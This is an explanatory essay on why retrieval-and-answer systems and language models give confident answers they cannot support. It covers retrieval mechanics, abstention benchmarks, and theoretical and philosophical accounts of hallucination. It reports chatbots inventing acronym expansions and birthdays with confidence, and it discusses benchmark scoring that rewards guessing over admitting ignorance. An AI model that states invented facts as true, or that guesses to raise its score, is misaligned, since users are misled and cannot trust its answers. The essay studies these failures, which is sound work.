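# Why retrieval-and-answer systems give confident answers they cannot support

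## How retrieval-and-answer systems work, and what counts as a failure

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. The system first fetches passages that it ranks as relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Assistants that answer from a company's files usually work this way, and so do the written summaries at the top of many web searches. The passages give the model a source besides its parametric memory, which is what it can state from training alone. When the passages do not contain the answer, the system often replies just as confidently.

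Three chatbots gave confident wrong answers when asked "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The initials stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, which none of the three named. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". An older Claude model also failed to name the guild. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) list the nonexistent "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" among its attempts in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT.

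ChatGPT's reply opened with a caveat that the initials can mean different things in different contexts. That caveat was only about which meaning applies, and ChatGPT then invented one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked where the initials came from. Declining in this way is called abstention.

### One question, from query to answer

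Suppose a film company runs a RAG system over its own contracts, letters and invoices, and an employee types in the PGGB question.

The retriever acts first. Before anyone asks a question, an encoder converts every passage in the files into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content near one another. When a question arrives, a matching encoder converts it too. The retriever scores each passage by the inner product of its vector and the question's, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It keeps the K passages with the highest scores, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes. The builder chooses K, often five.

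The second component is the generator, the language model that writes the reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) gave RAG its name. In its design, the generator produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the question, a retrieved passage and the tokens already written. The system weights possible answers by how highly the retriever rated the passage behind them. One version uses the same passage for the whole answer, and another can use a different passage for each token. Many later systems simply paste the top few passages into the model's prompt with the question.

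Now suppose that nothing in the company's files spells the name out. There is an invoice for "PGGB annual subscription", a letter that mentions a PGGB dinner, and a glossary of other abbreviations. The retriever ranks these at the top because nothing else is a closer match, and passes them on. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares semantic search with a web cache, which saves pages to speed up browsing. A cache reports a miss when it does not hold the page, whereas a semantic search always returns its top K passages, even when the answer is not in anything it has indexed. Those passages may well be relevant, naming the right people and events, but still lack the fact needed to answer the question. When passages do contain enough information to answer it, researchers call them sufficient context.

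In the 2020 design, the retriever turns scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the weights add up to one. Two passages that score 9 and 8 receive weights of about 73% and 27%, exactly the same as two passages that score 2 and 1, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The generator therefore receives weights that no longer carry any information the raw scores held about how poor the passages were as a group.

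One obvious remedy is to keep the raw retrieval scores and have the system decline to answer when the highest is low. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested this on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes some reasoning. A language model answered 1,384 questions, using the top five documents for each, and a second model marked the answers. The paper used AUROC to measure how well the top retrieval score predicted which answers were correct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the retrievers, the top score reached 0.513, and the best measure based on the gap between scores reached 0.573. BRIGHT is hard by design, and a cut-off may work better where questions and documents share vocabulary. BM25, a retriever that matches words, reached 0.573 on its top score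 alone, though even that is a weak basis for refusing to answer.

The generator then receives the invoice, the letter and the glossary. It continues the text in front of it, and "the documents do not say" is only one of many possible continuations. To make that continuation likely, the builder can put an instruction in the prompt, or a developer can train the model to decline in such cases. Another option is to add a separate check between the retriever and the generator, which judges whether the passages suffice before the generator runs. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* argues for this check on the ground that a RAG system cannot rely on the generator to detect missing evidence. A system that does detect it can abstain, search again or widen the search to the live web. Without any of these measures, the employee is likely to get an expansion of PGGB that sounds right for a film company.

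### Five ways it can turn out

What the employee receives falls under one of five headings, depending on the reply and on what was in the files.

| Outcome | The reply | What the files contain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | "Production Guild of Great Britain" | A letter that gives the name in full |
| Correct but unsupported | "Production Guild of Great Britain" | Only the initials |
| Wrong | "Perfect Guard Group Buy" | Either |
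| Abstained rightly | "The documents do not say" | Only the initials |
| Abstained wrongly | "The documents do not say" | A letter that gives the name in full |

A false answer and an unsupported answer are different faults, and a reply can have one without the other. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. That definition covers "Perfect Guard Group Buy" but not the second row, where the name is true but nothing in the files supports it. The model either drew the name from parametric memory or guessed, and the same process could as easily have produced a wrong one. An employee who only wants the name is unaffected, but the missing source is a problem for one who needs to cite a document or has no way to check the answer.

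An answer can also be supported but false, as when the letter misprints the name and the system copies it faithfully. Evaluators had to decide how to mark such answers long before language models wrote them. At TREC-9, the 2000 round of an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), judges could mark an answer incorrect, correct or not supported. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, they accepted an answer that the document backed "even if document is wrong", and under strict scoring they counted a right answer without support as wrong. These rules are sensible for testing whether a system reads its documents properly, but they don't guarantee that an accepted answer is true.

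Which of the two abstention rows applies depends on what the company wants from the system. Suppose the files contain only the initials, but the model can reliably supply the name from its training. If the company wants answers only from its files, declining is right. If it wants a general assistant, declining is over-abstention, a refusal to answer a question the system could have answered correctly. Test designers have to choose one of these standards before they mark any answers.

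It also has to keep the rows apart, which the usual headline score, accuracy, does not do. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it counts wrong answers and both kinds of abstention the same way. A score based only on attempted questions leaves out abstentions altogether. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial RAG products that were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted but declined between 0.2% and 11.1% of questions. A score on attempted questions therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions attempted.

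Another property is calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct, just as it rains on about 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

### Tests that accept "no answer"

Early tests of question-answering systems contained only questions with answers, so a system had no reason to abstain. TREC's question-answering track, which began in 1999, changed this in 2001. Questions were no longer guaranteed to have an answer in the collection, and a system could return "NIL" to indicate that it had found none, according to the abstract of that year's overview in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001). The organisers set 500 questions and later dropped eight. NIL was the correct response to 49 of the remaining 492, or about one in ten.

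The systems were poor at recognizing unanswerable questions. A system that returned NIL to everything would have been right 10% of the time, and NIST's *Detecting No Answer* lists only five runs whose NILs were right more than a quarter of the time. The best run returned NIL 41 times and was right 31 times. Another run found more of the unanswerable questions, 38 of the 49, but it returned NIL 120 times, and 82 of those were mistakes. QUANTUM, a system from Montreal, looked for a sharp drop in score between its candidate answers, an early method similar to the score gaps in *The Magnitude Mirage*.

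The organisers also invited each system to name a final answer or reply "UNSURE". According to NIST's *Final Answer*, they wanted this as well as NIL because recognising that the collection holds no answer is a different task from recognising that the system doesn't know. The experiment yielded too little data to analyse, and more than half of the systems never replied "UNSURE".

By 2004 the best system had improved considerably. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, reports results for a test in which NIL was the correct answer to 22 of 230 short factual questions. The top run, from Language Computer Corporation, correctly returned NIL for 12 of the 22 and wrongly returned it only twice. The runner-up, from Bangor, caught 19 but also returned 58 mistaken NILs. Of the best runs from the ten leading groups, seven caught fewer than a third of the unanswerable questions.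 IBM's never returned NIL and still came fifth, because a system that ignored the unanswerable questions lost less than a tenth of the marks.

The original SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford, gave a system a paragraph and a question whose answer was always a stretch of words in the paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pointed out that a system could therefore succeed by choosing whichever words seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported them. To remove this shortcut, SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 new questions, written by paid crowdworkers, that the paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection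 Act of 1940. The crowdworker's question was "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The text never names the treaty, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act is the plausible wrong answer.

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system the researchers tried had an F1 score of 85.8 on the original set, but the same architecture scored 66.3 on the new set. People's scores fell only from 91.2 to 89.5. About half of the new test questions had no answer, so a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The best system's score was closer to that than to the human score.

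Scores dropped because the unanswerable questions were written so that the passage contained a plausible wrong answer. Roughly half of all wrong answers to these questions, from both machines and people, matched that answer exactly. When a program made the unanswerable questions instead, by swapping names and numbers or by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article, the best scores were at least 15 points higher, so the presence of unanswerable questions was not enough to cause the drop. Lack of practice does not explain it either, since the systems had trained on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions and the researchers had tuned each system's threshold for abstaining. A RAG system faces the same problem whenever its retriever works moderately well, because passages close to the topic contain many names and dates of the right type.

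Those 2018 systems were far weaker at reading comprehension than today's models. Yet in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of abstention for RAG, twelve models using the benchmark's standard retriever declined to answer only 54.7% of the time, on average, when they should have.

All such tests depend on someone establishing that the answer is absent, which is hard in a large collection. TREC's organisers accepted NIL only if their assessor had found no answer and no competing system had returned a correct, supported one. The second condition mattered because participants found answers to some questions for which the assessors had found none, according to NIST's *Main Task* (2002). Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their supposedly unanswerable questions and found that seven had answers.

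The reason a question lacks an answer matters too. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions from two widely used datasets. Some were too ill-formed to answer, some rested on a false premise, and others had answers on the web that the retrieval step had missed. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) attributes between 50% and 74% of the unanswerable labels in one of those datasets, TyDi QA, to such misses. A better retriever can find the missing answer, which makes abstaining wrong even though the label still treats it as right. In SemEval Task 8, a shared competition in 2026, 27 systems retrieved relevant passages for a question that the organisers had marked as having none. Participants also noticed that every unanswerable item in the answer-writing part came with no passages, so a system could learn when to abstain by checking whether it had received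 any text.

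## First explanation: training statistics and test scoring reward guessing

In the 2004 TREC test, IBM's system never reported that an answer was missing and still came fifth. Kalai and colleagues argue that today's tests reward guessing in much the same way, and that this is one of two reasons language models give confident answers they cannot support. The other is pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model trained this way will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text was true. Developers use later stages of training to remove the falsehoods, but they judge their progress largely on tests that give full marks for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

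Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in revised form the following April. The pretraining half consists of mathematical proofs. The half about tests relies on a short calculation and a survey of ten benchmarks, so it is easier to follow but less certain.

### Why true training text still leads to false answers

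In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of both papers, and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

The model got the format right every time. Date formats, like spelling and grammar, follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them from examples. A model that has never come across a person's birthday cannot work it out from their name and career.

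This doesn't mean the model has to answer wrongly. A program that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a factual error, and neither does one that only recites true documents from its training text. But pretraining adjusts a model until the probabilities it assigns to texts resemble the frequencies of those texts in the training distribution, the idealised source of the training text, and both programs match those frequencies poorly. The proof shows that a model that matches them closely but not perfectly will make certain errors.

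Kalai and colleagues get there by way of an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are falsehoods drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test without extra training. It computes the probability of each statement and accepts those above a cut-off. The bound links its mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it produces when it writes:

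generative error ≥ 2 × misclassification error − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts, and E is the set of errors, meaning texts that are plausible but false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. Gibberish belongs to neither.
- The generative error is the probability that a text the model writes falls in E.
- The misclassification error is the share of the half-true, half-false test that the model gets wrong when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
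- δ (delta) concerns the texts to which the model gives a probability above that cut-off. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a falsehood appears in the test with how often the model writes it. Falsehoods make up half the test and are equally likely, so each appears with probability 1/(2|E|). The model accepts only statements it writes with probability above 1/|E|, so it writes any falsehood it accepts more than twice as often as the test includes it.

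The model can also wrongly reject true statements. Suppose these make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is close to zero, about 30% of what the model writes must also fall below the cut-off. Very little of that can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be false, so the share of false output below the cut-off is about twice the 15% error on the test.

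A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the birthdays of 100 people and spreads its probability evenly over all 36,500 ways of pairing a person with a day of the year. Of these statements, 100 are true and 36,400 are false. Each has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the cut-off of 1/36,400, so the model classifies them all as false. Half the statements in the test are true, so its misclassification error is 50%. No statement has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 100% minus 100/36,400, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 36,400/36,500, which also rounds to 99.73%.

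In a talk with the same title as the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala summarizes the bound roughly as saying that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will hallucinate. He adds that this summary is incomplete, since a model could always reply "I don't know". The term δ covers that case. A model that only writes "I don't know" puts all its probability on one reply that makes up only a small part of the training distribution, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies that it makes any errors.

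Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 40% of the training distribution, but the model generates them only 30% of the time. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and scaling the others down to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. Training rewards better predictions, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment will learn to do so.

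Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. It is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, where confidence matches accuracy, because it compares two totals at a single cut-off. The model in the birthday example has a δ of zero even though it has no information about the birthdays.

The result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Chatbots use models with further training, which can increase δ. The preprint reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated in their sense, but they reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound explains how a tendency to invent birthdays arises, but not why it persists in finished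 products.

### Facts that appear only once

The same method estimates how often a base model should hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) gave an earlier version of this result, which covered statements generated without a preceding question and did not account for "I don't know" responses. The newer theorem covers both questions and "I don't know" responses.

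The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised for finding the probability of something that hasn't yet appeared in a sample. Suppose a million training sentences each give someone's birthday, and 200,000 of them, or a fifth, are about people who appear only once. With so many people appearing only once, there are probably many more who haven't appeared at all. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next sentence will be about one of them. The model has no evidence about that person's birthday, so any date it gives is almost certainly wrong.

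The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%, and its full form is:

generative error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question in the training data. m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. If that number varies between questions, m is the smallest value. The second-to-last term allows for chance variation in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm.

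That allowance is large unless there are very many examples. With s at 20%, δ at zero and a million birthday examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7%. With a billion examples it is 18.9%, so the papers' figure of "at least about 20%" holds only for a very large body of text.

Also, s is a share of examples, not people. If ten sentences give birthdays, eight for Einstein and one each for two other people, s is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate is weighted the same way, by how often each question comes up. The theorem therefore allows a model to be wrong about most people's birthdays but rarely wrong about the ones mentioned most often.

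By contrast, nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so s is close to zero and the theorem does not imply that models must make errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong in practice.

The theorem holds even when the training text contains many examples of "I don't know". Adding more would not stop a model from guessing, because people write "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, which has little to do with what a model has learned. A model that imitates them will decline about as often as they did, on the same questions, and guess at the rest.

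In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues also show that a base model need not make many more errors than the theorem requires. They describe a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen even once. For questions it has never seen answered, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. This learner has a δ of zero and an error rate of at most about s. It answers correctly about facts it saw once, so all its mistakes concern facts it never saw.

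### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Neither assumption is true of real systems, so the authors expect real error rates to be higher. This is plausible, but they don't prove it for every case.

The once-seen result requires more assumptions. Every question must have one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions, and there must be only one way to write it. Birthdays fit this description well. The PGGB question from the previous section fits it less well, because the letters rule out most names and a model might guess that an organisation whose initials end in B is British. When there is a partial pattern like this, a model can do better than chance on facts it has never seen, and the guaranteed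 minimum error rate falls.

Invented references are hard to explain with this theorem. Academics list their publications on web pages and CVs and cite one another's work, so most references should appear more than once in the training text. The minimum error rate set by the theorem would then be low, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a minimum and that a poor model may cause further errors. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

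The clearest example of a poor model in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models receive text in tokens that often span several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. If the two models had similar training data, the difference comes from the models themselves, not from rare facts.

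This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the theorem can explain. The theorem sets only a minimum for hallucination, so it can't predict the total, and extra hallucination can't count against it. It would fail only if a calibrated base model made too few errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucination, once-seen facts and calibration.

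### Why guessing beats abstaining

Developers could in principle train a base model to abstain whenever it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Suppose a model's best guess has probability q of being right. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while errors and abstentions earn 0. Guessing therefore earns q points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. The authors prove a general version that holds whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answers.

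OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, gives the example of a model that guesses an unknown birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, the model would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong. It would still score higher on accuracy than a model that answered none of them.

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. A guess earns 1 with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q, so its average score is q − L(1 − q). Abstaining still earns 0. The guess is worth making only if

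q − L(1 − q) > 0, which rearranges to q > L/(1 + L).

The correctness threshold, t, is L/(1 + L). The table gives t for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use, along with the average score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
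| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative points by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. For example, giving 0.75 points for an abstention creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error. The authors use this version in their experiment because they think it is easier to understand.

### Two models that change places

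SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's small models on it. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and declined 63.2%. Subtracting L times the wrong answers from the correct ones gives these scores per 100 questions:

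| Penalty (L) | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | o4-mini |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | GPT-5-mini |
| 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | GPT-5-mini |
| 9 | −670.6 | −171.2 | GPT-5-mini |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score equally when a wrong answer loses about 0.08 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 8%. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who would deduct even a tenth of a point for a wrong answer.

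OpenAI's post gives somewhat different figures, taken from the company's report on GPT-5. In that report, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while the newer model, listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. With these figures, the newer model moves ahead at an even smaller penalty, about 0.04 per wrong answer.

With a penalty of 1 for each error, both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it attempted, and o4-mini on 21%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, is much better at abstaining, but it still answers many questions that it is more likely to get wrong than right.

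These scores apply a penalty that was not stated in the questions. A model might answer fewer questions if the penalty were stated, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to include their scoring rules in each question.

InfoQ (2025) reported a Hacker News commenter's objection that more than half of the newer model's replies would be "I don't know" and that nobody would use such a product. The 52% abstention rate applies only to SimpleQA, which includes obscure questions such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. Most people probably ask chatbots about less obscure things, so they would see fewer refusals. The commenter may still be right that users dislike refusals. In that case, developers would have a commercial reason to encourage guessing, and changing the benchmarks would not remove it.

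### What popular benchmarks reward

SimpleQA at least records abstentions separately. To find out how more influential tests treat them, Kalai and colleagues looked at four public leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine several existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are single benchmarks. Together they yielded ten benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know".

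| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Program checks whether the model followed instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Language model compares with the correct answer | None |
| WildBench | Language model gives a mark out of 10 | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
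| MATH (hardest level) | Language model compares with the correct answer | None |
| MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Software tests check a code fix | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice, or language model compares with the correct answer | None |

Even the exception, WildBench, may favour guessing. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Four of the ten benchmarks also use a language model to mark answers, and such judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards guessing.

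Unlike most benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well calibrated each model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that reporting calibration is no substitute for penalising errors. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a perfect calibration score despite hallucinating every time. If its answers were all correct but still given with 0% confidence, it would have the worst possible score.

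Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and two of the authors chose them. The selection seems fairly typical, though, since Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's own announcements give results on several of the same tests. Abstaining matters more on some of these tests than on others. IFEval asks for things like a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and a model that replied "I don't know" would have failed to do the task. The argument is strongest for tests of knowledge such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can lack the answer and an honest person would admit it.

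There are also signs that test scoring is changing. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with L = 1. Under this rule, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold may be too low for a question about the safe load of a lift and too high for one about an acronym.

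### How much of the argument is new

The complaint that the paper's ideas are not new is partly fair. Kalai and colleagues trace error penalties back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Under what is now called Chow's rule, a system accepts its most probable answer only if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. With the scores used here, that threshold is L/(1 + L).

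Some exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. The preprint lists several Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE as examples.

Some coverage nevertheless presented the work as a breakthrough. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggested that OpenAI may have found the answer to a problem that the industry had only moderately reduced in three years. OpenAI was more modest about the scoring proposal, writing in its post that "This idea is not new" before explaining what the authors think they have added.

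Their main addition is a proposal to build the penalties into widely used tests, because a developer whose model does well on one of the existing hallucination benchmarks can still lose ground on dozens of accuracy tests. They also want each question to state its penalty. Most earlier work applied penalties only when marking, though the preprint credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with already putting them in the prompt.

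They say that, to their knowledge, the theoretical link between judging statements and generating them is new. This seems the more substantial contribution, because it places invented birthdays and miscounted letters in one framework and extends the 2024 result to models that can abstain. But the case for penalising errors doesn't depend on this link, so someone who rejected every assumption about pretraining could still accept the calculation that leads to t.

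### Who benefits, and what remains unproven

Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, whose models these benchmarks rank. The fourth, Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests. OpenAI stands to gain from the proposal in at least one way, because its newer small model scores slightly worse than its predecessor on accuracy but far better under any substantial penalty for wrong answers. The argument also shifts some of the blame for hallucination from the companies that train models to the people who design tests.

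These interests matter more for the claim that benchmarks are the reason hallucination persists. A developer sets its own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers without waiting for any leaderboard to change. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank no answer above a wrong one. The interests don't affect the proofs, which other mathematicians can check, or the survey, which describes published scoring rules.

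The authors reply that a developer who does this will fall in the rankings. They have some evidence from a test in which four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell, but so did accuracy in every case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%.

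That experiment shows the incentive but can't show how far it has shaped the models people use. Kalai and colleagues state that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout, including when they choose data and algorithms. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results, which the *Nature* article does not do. OpenAI's post acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The company also released GPT-5 mini despite its lower SimpleQA accuracy, so at least one developer has accepted a small loss on a benchmark in return for far fewer wrong answers.

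## Second explanation: language models have no access to what is true

Kalai and colleagues assume that a model that loses points for wrong answers can learn to decline the questions it would get wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a language model cannot detect when its words lack a basis in fact. Different rewards can therefore change how often it guesses, but they can't remove the cause of its unsupported answers. If they are right, a RAG system needs something outside the model to decide whether its documents contain the answer.

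### A system built to continue text

The argument starts from the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer computes the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. Pretraining improves these predictions by comparing them with real text, but it never checks whether a sentence is true.

Inside the model, each token is a vector, and tokens that occur in similar contexts lie close together. "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" are close because writers mention them together. Ackermann and Emanuilov call this arrangement a "pseudo-ontology". It records only how people use words, although it looks like a map of things and their relations.

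A likely continuation is usually true when the training text is plentiful, but when it is sparse, the model still writes whatever fits the pattern. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect this to produce invented details about obscure people, references to works that don't exist, and causal links between things that merely appear together in text. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is an error of this kind, since it fits the initials PGGB as well as the real name does.

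Proponents of this explanation accept that models sometimes write "I don't know", but they regard the phrase as one more pattern of text, which a model produces in contexts that resemble those where it learned the phrase. They argue that rewards can make the phrase more common but can't make the model use it specifically when it lacks the answer, because nothing inside the model represents ignorance. On their account, a fact that is rare in the training text and a fact that is missing from it both produce a weak signal.

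A transformer must always generate a continuation, but "I don't know" is a continuation, so this requirement does not show that a transformer cannot decline to answer. The argument about weak signals is better, but a model could still learn to write "I don't know" whenever the signal is weak. It would then decline some questions it could have answered and still get others wrong, but it would invent fewer answers than a model that never declined.

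Ackermann and Emanuilov also describe their opponents as blaming incentives, but that is only half of what Kalai and colleagues say. In their proofs about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the fitting of text, much as Ackermann and Emanuilov do. The two groups disagree about whether later training can correct the problem.

### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov cite as evidence their earlier experiment with a "Licensing Oracle", a program that checks a model's answers before the user sees them. The oracle has a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them, and rules about which entries are valid and what follows from them. It checks each answer against the graph and either releases it or forces an abstention, regardless of how confident the model is.

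They tested the oracle on two datasets of factual questions, one about U.S. rivers and one about philosophers. Every answer the oracle released was correct, and its performance differed by less than 2% between the datasets. They report that without the oracle, the model kept giving false answers even when prompting or fine-tuning had given it the option to abstain.

*Incentives or Ontology?* doesn't name the model, say how many questions it answered or give its error rate without the oracle. It also doesn't report what share of questions were answered, so the oracle could have achieved its perfect record by blocking nearly everything. An oracle that releases only what a correct database confirms can't let a falsehood through, whichever model it checks. The result shows that the oracle works, but it doesn't show that changing incentives would fail. Like the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues,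 the paper doesn't report a comparison of the same model trained under different rewards.

The design may still be good where someone can write the relevant facts into a database. A film company's contracts and letters are harder to use because someone must first turn them into a graph, which can introduce errors.

### Speech without concern for truth

Philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow made a related case in their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit". They take the word from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

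Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The term therefore also covers an answer that is correct but unsupported. The three Glasgow philosophers hold that a model produces the true name and the invented one by the same process, so treating only the second as a malfunction is misleading. They also dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

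"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. The hard kind involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and the soft kind does not. The paper firmly concludes that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. Its claim about the hard kind is more tentative, because that depends on whether a program can have intentions, perhaps because of how people designed it.

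They also don't expect a database to solve the problem. A model that consults one receives more text to continue from, and it can send the wrong query or misread the result. For example, they report that GPT-4 had difficulty phrasing problems for Wolfram Alpha, a mathematics program. That evidence dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well current models use such tools.

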